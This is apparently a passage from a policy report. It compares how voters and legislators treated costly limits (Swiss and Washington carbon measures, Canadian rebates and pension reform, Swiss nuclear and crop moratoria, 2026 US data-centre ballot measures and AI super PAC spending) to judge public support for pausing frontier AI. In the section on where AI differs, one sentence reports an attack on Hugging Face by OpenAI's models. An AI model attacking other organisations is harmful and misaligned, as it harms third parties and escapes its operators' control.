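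The 90% figure describes differences in support between precincts, so it doesn't explain why support statewide fell short of 50%. If fear of higher bills had lowered support by ten points in every precinct, the differences between precincts would have stayed the same, and so would the 90%.

In 2021 the state legislature did what voters had refused to do and passed a cap on emissions, with Democrats in favour and Republicans opposed. The cap took effect in 2023. Businesses that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year must buy a permit for each ton, and the number of permits shrinks over time. In November 2024, 62% of voters rejected a measure to repeal the law.

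By keeping the cap on emissions, Washington voters probably accepted a higher cost than the carbon fee they had earlier rejected. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a fee of $15 a ton would have added about 13 cents to the price. Brian Heywood, the investor who financed the repeal campaign, said the cap added nearly 50 cents. He had reason to choose a high figure, but the state raised $2.15 billion from selling permits in roughly the first 17 months, according to *Initiative Measure No. 2117*, an unofficial guide to the vote. That is about $270 per resident, though companies may not have passed all of it on to customers.

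The polls moved towards the cap before the vote, the opposite of what had happened in Switzerland. Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 2117, Prohibit Carbon Tax Credit Trading* lists three surveys by the same pollster, each of about 400 people:

| Date in 2024 | For repeal | Against repeal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 31% | 28% |
| September | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| October | 31% | 46% | 23% |
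| Vote in November | 38% | 62% | – |

But the question changed between May and September. The later version, like the ballot paper, added that repeal would cut funding for transport, clean air, renewable energy and conservation. Nobody can tell how much of the swing came from the campaign and how much from the added wording. That wording listed what people would lose by voting Yes, much as opponents of the earlier charges had told voters what they would pay.

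Between October and the vote, support for repeal rose 7 points and opposition rose 16. If voters who had already decided didn't change their minds, the undecided voted No by more than two to one. A No vote kept the cap in 2024, whereas in 2018 it had meant no carbon fee. Undecided voters may prefer what they already have. If so, supporters of a limit do better when legislators pass it first and opponents have to win a vote to remove it.

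Campaign funding and alliances had also changed since 2018. Groups opposing repeal raised $22.8 million, compared with $17.4 million for groups supporting it, though both sides spent some of that money on other initiatives. Amazon, Microsoft and BP America all opposed repeal, although BP had spent heavily to defeat the fee in 2018. Companies that have bought permits and planned around a law may come to prefer it to starting again. An AI developer with one of the federal charters in the Sanders and Casar bill might likewise defend a system that kept out competitors, but a developer that the pause had stopped from training new models would have much less reason to do so.

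### Canada's carbon rebates

Canada tried to make a carbon charge popular by giving the money back. From April 2019 the federal government charged C$20 per tonne on fuels in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own, and the charge rose almost every year. Each household's rebate depended on its province and family size, not on how much it spent on fuel, so it still had a reason to burn less. Parliament's budget office estimated that 80% of households received more in rebates than they paid.

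Carbon pricing with rebates seemed to solve the problem of asking people to pay now for a benefit decades away, because most people got back more than they paid within months. A 2022 study by Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle, Kathryn Harrison and Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing*, tested whether this led people to support the policy.

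Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the carbon charge began and the first rebates arrived. The first survey included 3,313 people in five provinces, and 899 of them answered all five. In Ontario, where households received the rebate, support for carbon pricing ended within two percentage points of where it had started. In Saskatchewan it rose by five points, but only to 32%.

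Many people hadn't noticed the money, which arrived as a credit on one adult's tax return. Just after it went out, 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew that they had received it. People also underestimated the amount. The average guess was C$149 in Ontario, where the true figure for the people surveyed was C$217, and C$268 in Saskatchewan, where it was C$444.

Ignorance of the rebate was not the whole problem, because telling people the correct amount did not make them more supportive of the charge. The researchers showed half of a group of 605 people a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they also became more likely to think that it failed to cover what they paid. Conservative voters accounted for most of this effect.

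People who learned the exact amount of their rebate may have compared it with a cost they had overestimated. Someone who believes that carbon pricing adds C$600 a year to his bills would think a C$217 rebate too small to cover it. The experiment gave people no information about their costs, so it can't show whether correcting both figures would have worked better.

Switzerland has for years returned much of its carbon levy to the public through a discount on health insurance, but few people seem to notice. In a December 2019 survey of 1,050 Swiss residents, Mildenberger and colleagues found that 85% did not know about the discount. Showing people where it appeared on their insurance papers increased their support for the existing levy by 0.19 points on a four-point scale, but did not make them more willing to raise it. After the 2021 referendum, only 32% of Yes voters and 23% of No voters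 thought they had received a refund the year before, according to the University of St.Gallen (2021), although everyone had received about 87 francs.

The Canadian government later made its rebate easier to notice by paying it directly every three months from 2022 and renaming it the Canada Carbon Rebate in 2024. By then the charge had reached C$80 per tonne, or about 18 cents per litre of petrol, and the Conservative opposition was well ahead in the polls with a promise to "axe the tax". When Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025, he set the consumer charge, which his own Liberal Party had introduced, to zero from 1 April. The Liberals won the election four weeks later. A separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, which ordinary people seldom saw, stayed in place.

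Mildenberger and colleagues stopped collecting data when the charge was about a year old, so their study doesn't explain why it ended. High inflation after the pandemic was probably a large part of the reason. But the rebates did not win enough support to save the charge, even though most households received them.

### Canada's pension contributions

In 1995 Canada's chief actuary projected that the fund behind the Canada Pension Plan, the public scheme for workers outside Quebec, would run out by 2015. Workers and employers were together paying 5.4% of covered earnings at the time, and would have to pay 14.2% by 2030.

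The governments chose to pay more sooner. Contributions rose from 5.6% in 1996 to 9.9% in 2003, half from the worker and half from the employer, and a new board invested the surplus. Someone earning C$35,000 paid contributions on C$31,500 of it, so her own share went from C$882 a year to C$1,559, an increase of C$677. A similar worker in 2030 would pay C$677 less than the actuary had projected. (The rate was already due to climb, but more slowly, so the reform itself cost the first worker somewhat less than that.)

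Canadians never voted directly on this increase. By law, major changes to the plan need the consent of at least seven provinces containing two-thirds of the population. In February 1997 the federal finance minister, Paul Martin, reached an agreement with eight of the ten provinces, whose governments belonged to several parties. The Liberals won a federal election that June and passed the reform in December. Because so many parties had signed, few politicians could campaign against it.

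The increase has lasted. Contributions stayed at 9.9% until 2019, when governments began raising them again to pay for larger pensions. By 2025 the fund held more than C$700 billion. The rule that makes the plan hard to change also makes the increase hard to reverse. Under the reform, contributions also rise automatically if an actuary finds them too low and the governments can't agree on a remedy.

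Canada held no referendum, so the case shows only that Canadians put up with paying more, not that they would have chosen to. They also weren't paying mainly for people not yet born. A 35-year-old in 1997 would reach 65 in 2027, well after the old fund was due to run out, so she was partly protecting her own pension. Workers close to retirement got the worst deal, but they had only a few years of higher contributions left to pay.

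### Swiss halts on nuclear plants and modified crops

In September 1990, four years after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, 54.5% of Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants. This is one of the few times a whole country has voted to pause a technology. The same day, voters rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power altogether, which 47.1% supported.

At least 7% of voters must therefore have supported the halt but not the phase-out. The halt cost them little because the country's five reactors, which supplied about 40% of its electricity, could keep running, and Switzerland could import more power from France. The losses fell mainly on companies that might have built new plants, and public opposition had already forced some of them to give up a large project near Basel in 1988.

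The halt lapsed in 2000. In May 2003, 58.4% of voters rejected renewing it for another ten years. The new proposal was stricter than the old one, since it would also have made it harder to run reactors for longer than 40 years. Chernobyl had happened 17 years earlier, and opponents warned about the economy and the electricity supply. In the same vote, 66% rejected a full phase-out, so opinion had shifted against both the halt and the phase-out.

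In 2008, Swiss electricity companies applied to build three new nuclear plants. They had not started building any of them when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. The Swiss government suspended the applications within days. In 2017 voters approved an energy law that banned new plants, and in 2025 the government proposed lifting that ban.

A 17-year gap between two limits did no lasting harm because a nuclear plant takes a decade or more to plan and build. A company with enough chips can train a frontier model in months, so if a pause on AI lapsed, developers could build the systems it was meant to prevent before the next accident renewed support for limits.

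Switzerland's other halt, on growing genetically modified crops, has lasted much longer. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters, including a majority in every canton, approved a five-year moratorium against the advice of the government and parliament. Scientists could still run field trials. Parliament has since renewed the moratorium several times, most recently until 2030.

The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops has survived partly because few people want it to end. Swiss farmers have little use for the main modified crops, which are maize and soya varieties suited to large fields, and they can charge more for food advertised as free of genetic modification. Farmers are well organised and benefited from the moratorium at once, so they had a reason to defend it. Parliament also handled the renewals, so supporters didn't need to win another popular vote each time.

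The moratorium has outlasted one of its justifications, which was to allow time for research. In 2012 a national research programme reported that it had found no risks to health or the environment from the genetic engineering of crops, but Parliament renewed the moratorium anyway. This gives people a reason to fear that an AI pause would become permanent, though supporters can also use it to show that a pause can last in a democracy.

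### Comparing the cases

| Measure | Cost people could see | Benefit to people then alive | Substitute | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss CO2 Act | High: fuel, heating, flights | Mostly decades away | Some, often expensive | Voters | Rejected in 2021 |
| Swiss climate law | Low: subsidies from the budget | Subsidies soon, climate later | Yes, with subsidies | Voters | In force since 2025 |
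| Washington carbon charges | High: fuel and electricity | Tax cuts or projects soon, climate later | Some | Voters | Rejected in 2016 and 2018 |
| Washington cap | Medium: hidden in prices | Projects soon, climate later | Some | Legislature, then voters | Kept in 2024 |
| Canadian carbon charge | High, with rebates few people valued | Rebates within months, climate later | Some | Parliament | Ended after six years |
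| Canadian pension increase | Medium: pay deductions | Their own pensions, years later | Private saving | Federal and provincial governments | Still in force |
| Swiss nuclear halt | Low | Less risk of an accident | Existing plants, imports | Voters | Lapsed in 2000 |
| Swiss crop halt | Low | Higher prices for some farmers at once | Ordinary seed | Voters, then parliament | In force since 2005 |

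People accepted measures with barely visible costs more readily than charges on their fuel. The size of the cost mattered less than one might expect. Canada kept a pension increase that raised workers' contributions by more than three-quarters but dropped a carbon charge that left most households better off.

A measure could succeed even when its benefits were distant, since the climate laws that passed would take as long to produce benefits as those that failed. Nearly all the measures that survived also gave something to people alive at the time, such as a subsidised heating system, a new bus route or a secure pension, but so did some that failed. Still, it is hard to name a measure on this list that people paid for mainly to benefit those not yet born.

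Having a substitute seems to have helped most with the two Swiss halts, because people could keep using electricity and eating bread as before. Exempting today's AI models would work similarly at first.

All the outright rejections came in popular votes, but voters also introduced both Swiss halts and rescued the cap in Washington. Avoiding a referendum would not necessarily protect a limit. The Canadian carbon charge never faced one, and fear of the next election was enough to end it. There are only eight measures, and they differ in too many ways for any comparison to isolate the effect of a single feature.

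### Where AI is different

The Swiss gave up very little by refusing modified maize, and after twenty years they still do without it easily. Advanced AI could offer much more, including medicines that people alive today would want for themselves. If progress continued abroad, Swiss or American patients might read about treatments they could not get at home, and each renewal of the pause would be harder than the last.

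International rivalry is also stronger over AI. Half of Swiss voters in 2021 agreed that acting alone on carbon was costly and did little good, although nobody thought Germany would threaten Swiss security by burning more coal. A country that pauses AI alone may fear for its security as well as its economy. The Swiss halts on nuclear power and modified crops did not raise that fear, because several neighbouring countries had also turned against one or the other, and foreign farmers who grew modified crops gained no power over Switzerland.

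The third difference may help supporters of a limit, because if the danger from AI is only a few years away, voters who accept the cost are protecting themselves, as Canadian workers were. But Canada's governments acted on a projection from an official actuary whose figures all sides used. Experts on AI disagree about how near and how large the danger is, and no official has comparable authority to settle the question.

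Accidents helped persuade voters to limit nuclear power, much as a projection helped persuade voters in the pension case. Swiss voters approved a halt four years after Chernobyl, rejected a halt thirteen years later, and banned new plants six years after Fukushima. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may have a similar effect on opinion about AI, but it killed nobody and many people have never heard of it. If a worse accident leads voters to accept a pause, they may have to decide whether to renew it after the accident has stopped worrying them.

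## What have voters done when AI was an election issue?

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review. The measures dealt with land, buildings and electricity, not with superintelligence or how companies train their models. But developers need large data centres to train those models, so these votes are the closest the public has come to voting on slowing AI.

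### The local measures

Later counts are higher. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, found 47 measures on election day. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and about 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes. McCauley (2026), in Ballotpedia's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, also reports 47 measures and 46 wins for that side, but for the whole year up to 13 November. The match seems to be a coincidence, since Ballotpedia counted only 41 measures on election day.

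Lundry also averaged the results for each type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

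(The last of the 47, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87%. It requires a very large data centre that wants a tax break to post a bond first.)

Bans did slightly better at the ballot than halts or size limits, although most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred standards to a ban. Different towns voted on different measures, and campaigners probably proposed bans where opposition was strongest. The ballots also generally offered only a limit or no limit, and that choice favoured bans in the survey too.

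Some of these votes will stop very little. Officials may ignore an advisory vote, and state laws often protect projects that already have approval. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned the rezoning of 546 acres, but the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed over the summer.

The most common limit was a cap on electrical power, usually 25 megawatts, which roughly separates ordinary data centres from the huge campuses that AI companies want. All seven temporary halts were in Maine, where 180 days was a typical length. Voters in Ottawa, Kansas, banned data centres above 25 megawatts for ten years, with about 72% in favour. Only voters can repeal or amend the ban during that time, according to O'Shea Becker in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*. Ottawa's city manager said the ban would exclude the town from consideration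 for some advanced developments, so voters gave up a chance of jobs and lower property taxes. But the city had already cancelled its contract with the developer, and voters did not have to turn down a definite sum.

### Two towns that voted the other way

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, did have a definite sum in taxes to lose. Applied Digital was already building a large data centre there, with Oracle as the expected customer. Residents proposed requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved any large industrial project. A councilman told the Bloomberg reporters Thornton and Ford that if the measure passed, Applied Digital might try to remove its site from the town's boundaries, and the town would lose the tax revenue. The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure, and about three-quarters of the roughly 430 voters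 rejected it.

The wording may also have affected the vote. Harwood's ballot did not use the words "data center", and Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, said that based on the town's description, "even I would've voted no".

On 1 December, about 65% of some 1,006 voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre. The town's council had already approved up to $55 billion in bonds, which the developer, Serverfarm, must repay, along with a 65% cut in property tax for 30 years, but opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote. Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports that a local legislator promised more than 200 permanent jobs, and that Serverfarm had given $150,000 to the school district. Debra Hobbs, who helped to force the vote, regretted that people "did not think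 more long term". The vote was about financing, so rejecting the bonds might not have stopped the project.

Clarksville's two measures bring Ballotpedia's total for the year to 46 limits out of 49. Later in December, Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on a 180-day halt, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on sites that would draw 25 megawatts or more.

In both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had already begun and residents could expect some local benefit from the project, such as tax revenue or jobs. That fits the idea that people support a limit less when they would lose something by it themselves. But two small towns are too few to establish this, and some residents may have thought it was too late to stop the project.

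### A benefit nearby and a cost elsewhere

People who oppose data centres mostly talk about what it would be like to live near one, and less often about AI itself. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports the reasons they gave in their own words: 28% mentioned the environment, including water, 15% their quality of life, including noise, and 10% utility bills. Another 13% distrusted AI or the industry. In an October poll that OpenAI paid TrueDot.ai to run, electricity bills came first at 23%, while 15% chose harms from AI.

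Voters also oppose data centres more when they are closer to home. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Someone who mainly wanted to slow AI would have little reason to care where a data centre was built.

The price of electricity also affects support. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Politico poll from early 2026 in which 37% of Americans supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. More than half of that drop came with the first $5, so many people seem to have objected to paying anything at all.

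This is one of the few AI polls to include a monthly price, but voters would pay the $5 only if building went ahead, so opposing it saves them money. A pause on frontier AI would instead require them to give something up. If people respond to that loss the same way, even a small visible charge could greatly reduce support.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blocked data centre would have added $1 billion to the national economy. Spread evenly over 340 million Americans, that is about $3 each, so a town of 12,000 people loses roughly $35,000. If the data centre would also have added $5 a month to the bills of the town's 5,000 households, blocking it saves them $300,000 a year. The town comes out ahead unless it was counting on the tax revenue, as Harwood was, and people elsewhere bear nearly all of the loss. (The saving on bills is less certain than the quiet, because a data centre in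 the next county may use the same grid and raise the town's prices anyway.)

By contrast, voters who approve a limit that mainly protects future people pay for it themselves, while much of the benefit goes to people they will never meet. The local votes therefore show that Americans will stop a data centre to protect their own water and bills, but provide little evidence about whether they would pay to protect anyone else.

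Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ban, wanted to spread computing across towns rather than reduce it overall. She suggested putting a 25-megawatt data centre in each of Ottawa, Osawatomie and Paola, so that no town had to host all of it.

### Could local votes still slow AI?

Supporters of limits can reply that voters' motives don't matter much if the votes slow AI anyway. Enough local bans would make large sites scarcer and more expensive, and companies would wait longer for the computing power to train their next models. The National Law Review notes that data centres with approval and power are already becoming more valuable.

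But 41 towns and counties are a very small part of the United States, and analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think projects may simply move to other states. The caps also allow a good deal of AI. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a 25-megawatt site can run roughly 12,000 to 17,000 chips. Barnett's figure for training a frontier model was 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so one such site might be enough for a smaller frontier model, and a company could link several for a larger one.

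The other reply is that these campaigns bring opponents of AI together. In *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, Trish describes alliances of environmentalists, farmers, people with high electricity bills and defenders of local control. Strongly Republican Edgewater, Florida, and strongly Democratic Alhambra, California, both voted for bans. In Ottawa, Christopher is a Republican and her fellow organiser Kim Conard is a Democrat. They kept campaigning after the city cancelled the project, so at least some of these groups can continue after the project they opposed has ended.

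It is unknown whether they would go on to campaign for a pause on training. Harwood shows how easily a group can run out of energy. Swartz paid for some of the campaign himself and said afterwards, "I don't know how much more in the tank I have."

### How much AI mattered in the vote for Congress

By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NBC's exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted or had voted early. Voters can hold that opinion without letting it affect their choice of candidate, and pollsters measured its influence in several ways:

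| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress | 23% |
| NBC exit poll | They were a "crucial" or "major" factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot.ai, first asked whether there was any influence | Those positions influenced their vote | 33% |
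| TrueDot.ai | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

The NBC and AP polls agree more closely than the headlines suggest. In both, about a quarter of voters called the subject crucial, and NBC's figure of 56% also includes those who called it major. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes data centres as "a top issue" for a majority, which overstates the result because voters could call as many issues crucial or major as they liked. About 90% gave one of those ratings to government corruption, 89% to the cost of living and 74% to the war in Iran.

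News reports also disagree about what NBC asked. Lundry says the question was about "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. If the question combined the two, voters who feared losing their jobs to AI would have given the same answer as voters who disliked a building site near their homes, and that answer would not show whether either group supported limits on frontier AI.

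TrueDot's results show how easily a question's wording can raise such figures. Half of its 1,952 respondents, chosen at random, were asked how much data centres had influenced their vote. The others were first asked whether data centres had influenced it at all, and the share reporting some influence was 24 points lower. Many people seem to take "how much" to imply that the answer shouldn't be "none".

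OpenAI had an interest in data centres looking unimportant, so the 3% figure deserves some suspicion. But random assignment makes the comparison between the two versions hard to manipulate, and data centres also rank low in other polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Respondents to a Marquette poll in Wisconsin ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

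NBC also asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from six options. The economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*, a Romanian account of the poll. AI was not among the options, so the results don't show how voters would rank it.

### AI or Trump?

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia campaigned partly on hard-line positions on data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". One investment analyst told Reuters the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Donald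 Trump.

Voters' answers give little support to that view. In the NBC poll, 63% disapproved of Trump's performance, and 44% said they had voted partly to oppose him. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which reports on the AP Voter Poll, describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him. Democrats would probably have gained seats even if nobody had mentioned data centres.

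The August survey offers some evidence that AI helped Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. The researchers still found a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic after controlling for party, ideology and personal characteristics. But loyal Democrats may have turned against data centres because their party did, which would produce the same link without winning the party any votes. Most Republicans who spoke to CBS also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

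The Texas result is also hard to interpret because voters had to decide which candidate to believe as much as which policy they preferred. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called the state the future "epicenter of AI development", then announced during the campaign that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and beat him. Abbott's reversal is better evidence of what politicians feared than of why he lost.

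A more useful test would compare the swing to the Democrats in places with large data centre projects with the swing in similar places without them. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

### The campaign groups

AI became the main focus of two networks of *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name), wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

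| Group | Spending | Candidates for Congress it backed | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |

NDTV Profit published these figures while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a lower total of $79 million from a tracker that covers only House and Senate seats.

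Opponents of regulation won 85% of their races in the table, compared with 59% for supporters, but many of the opponents' candidates held safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect 38 winners even if its money has no effect. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future did take a risk in South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

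Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its winning candidates included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. But seven of its 17 candidates lost, and some of its Democrats may have won because of the national swing.

### The Bores primary

The two networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier AI in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the combined total lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

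Bores came second. NDTV Profit calls his defeat perhaps the industry group's best-known achievement, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could reject Bores without rejecting AI regulation. They may also have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. Bores's defeat doesn't show that the industry's money decides elections either, because the AI money on his side was nearly twice as much. It does suggest that $15 million and a record of writing AI law are not enough to win a primary when a rival takes a similar position.

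The victory may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested, and the group spent only about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Safe seats also appeal to lobbies because their holders stay in Congress and may remember who helped them.

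Candidates on opposing sides sometimes supported similar policies. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates Leading the Future helped most, called for "federal guardrails". Valerie Foushee, whom Public First supported, promised federal standards on transparency and accountability. Neither proposal would pause the training of larger models, and a pause would also stop work at Anthropic, Public First's best-known backer. Public First's victories are therefore evidence, at most, that voters will elect people who favour mandatory standards.

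## Do elected representatives act on this support?

No legislature appears to have passed a law that stops or caps the development of frontier AI. As of early December 2026, the strictest existing laws required developers to disclose information, test their models or submit to audits, although about half to two-thirds of Americans told pollsters they supported a pause. This gap between public support and law may come partly from the incentives politicians face when a policy's burdens come before its benefits.

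### Why politicians put off costs

Alan Jacobs, the political scientist who ran the pension and road experiments with Scott Matthews, calls a measure of this kind a *policy investment*. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing* (Jacobs, 2004), an early draft of his theory, defines it as a policy that imposes short-term costs on society, accumulates the resources and dedicates them to a long-term purpose. A pause on AI fits this definition loosely, since it accumulates time for safety research.

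Every government that wants re-election has a reason to deliver benefits quickly and put off costs, but some invest much more than others. In the late 1990s South Korea harvested less than a tenth of what its forests grew each year, while Belgium and Finland harvested almost three-quarters. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, Britain's public debt fell from about 75% of national output to under 30%, and Belgium's rose from 50% to 120%.

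In his 2011 book *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs compared pension reforms in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States, and concluded that governments invest when three conditions hold together:

- they are safe enough from punishment at the next election;
- they expect the investment to bring society a worthwhile return;
- they have the institutional capacity to overcome the organised groups that oppose it.

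Canada's 1997 increase in pension contributions met all three conditions because the parties agreed on it, the official actuary provided a projection, and the governments had the power to enact it. A pause on AI would meet them less easily because legislators disagree about what it would achieve and a president who opposes it can veto it.

The best-known evidence on the first condition is Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compared federal disaster spending in each American county with the county's votes in presidential elections. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage, so voters rewarded the less useful kind of spending.

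A politician who backs a pause has the same problem, because a successful pause would look unnecessary to voters.

Later research is slightly more encouraging about voters' gratitude, at least for disaster relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) estimated that the German government's response to the floods of 2002 raised the governing party's vote by 7 percentage points in the affected areas that year. About a quarter of the gain remained in 2005, and none in 2009. Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) showed with a mathematical model that sensible voters may also refuse to reward prevention, because they cannot tell a necessary precaution from a wasteful one. If that is the reason, explaining the danger from AI more vividly won't be enough. Voters would also need a way to check that the politician's remedy was worthwhile.

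### How politicians chose between two bridges

Politicians may be more willing to invest than these incentives suggest. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) surveyed more than 1,500 elected politicians in over 400 Canadian local governments between 2020 and 2022. Each had to vote for either a quick repair to a decaying bridge, which would last ten years, or a new bridge, which would last at least 60 years but take five to build, with traffic diverted throughout. A majority chose the new bridge in every year of the survey.

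After the first year, the researchers rewrote the question to emphasize the long detours, serious congestion and frustrated residents. Support for the new bridge fell by about 12 points. They didn't assign the two versions at random, so something else that changed between 2020 and 2021 could have contributed. But support fell by nearly as much among politicians who answered both versions.

In 2022 the survey also asked politicians whether voters think about the short term or the long term. About 48% said voters lean towards the short term, 35% said the long term, and 17% chose the middle. Politicians who thought voters were most focused on the long term were 16 percentage points more likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters were most focused on the short term. Even the latter group had an estimated chance of about 52% of choosing the new bridge in the harsher version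 of the question.

This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since a councillor who likes long-term projects may assume that her voters do too. Sheffer and colleagues also conclude that politicians with faith in voters' patience react less to short-term costs. When the costs were made more vivid, support fell by 8 points among these politicians and by 13 points among the others. With only about 500 politicians in one group and 700 in the other, chance could easily explain that difference.

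The time left until the next election had no detectable effect on these decisions. That is surprising if fear of voters drives them, but most Canadian local politicians win re-election, so few had much to fear. Members of Congress in close races might behave differently.

The bridge question also left no room for the main disagreements among legislators about AI, which are whether the danger is real, whether limits would work, and whether rivals would gain an advantage. Everybody accepted that the old bridge was failing and that a new one would last 60 years, and no neighbouring town would gain an advantage during the work. The study therefore shows that many politicians will impose a cost when they are sure of the benefit, but it can't show what they do when they are unsure.

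No published survey appears to have measured national legislators' support for a pause on AI. In the closest study, Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most favoured government oversight of AI, and support among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

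### What legislatures have passed

The table sorts the main measures from the mildest to the strictest.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | Reporting duty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register, publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | Reporting duty |
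| Illinois's SB 315 | Submit to audits | Between a reporting duty and mandatory standards |
| European Union's AI Act | Test the largest models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Mandatory standards |

The European law comes closest to a binding limit. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold Sanders and Casar chose, and lets the European Commission have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market. But it doesn't cap training or require any delay. The American state laws are weaker. California's sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

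Two state legislatures did vote for something closer to a limit. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or enormous damage, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar prohibition in the first version of the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed it. Both prohibitions covered release, not training, and a developer that judged its own model safe could have gone ahead. Legislators may also have found it easy to vote yes if they expected the governor to veto or weaken the bill.

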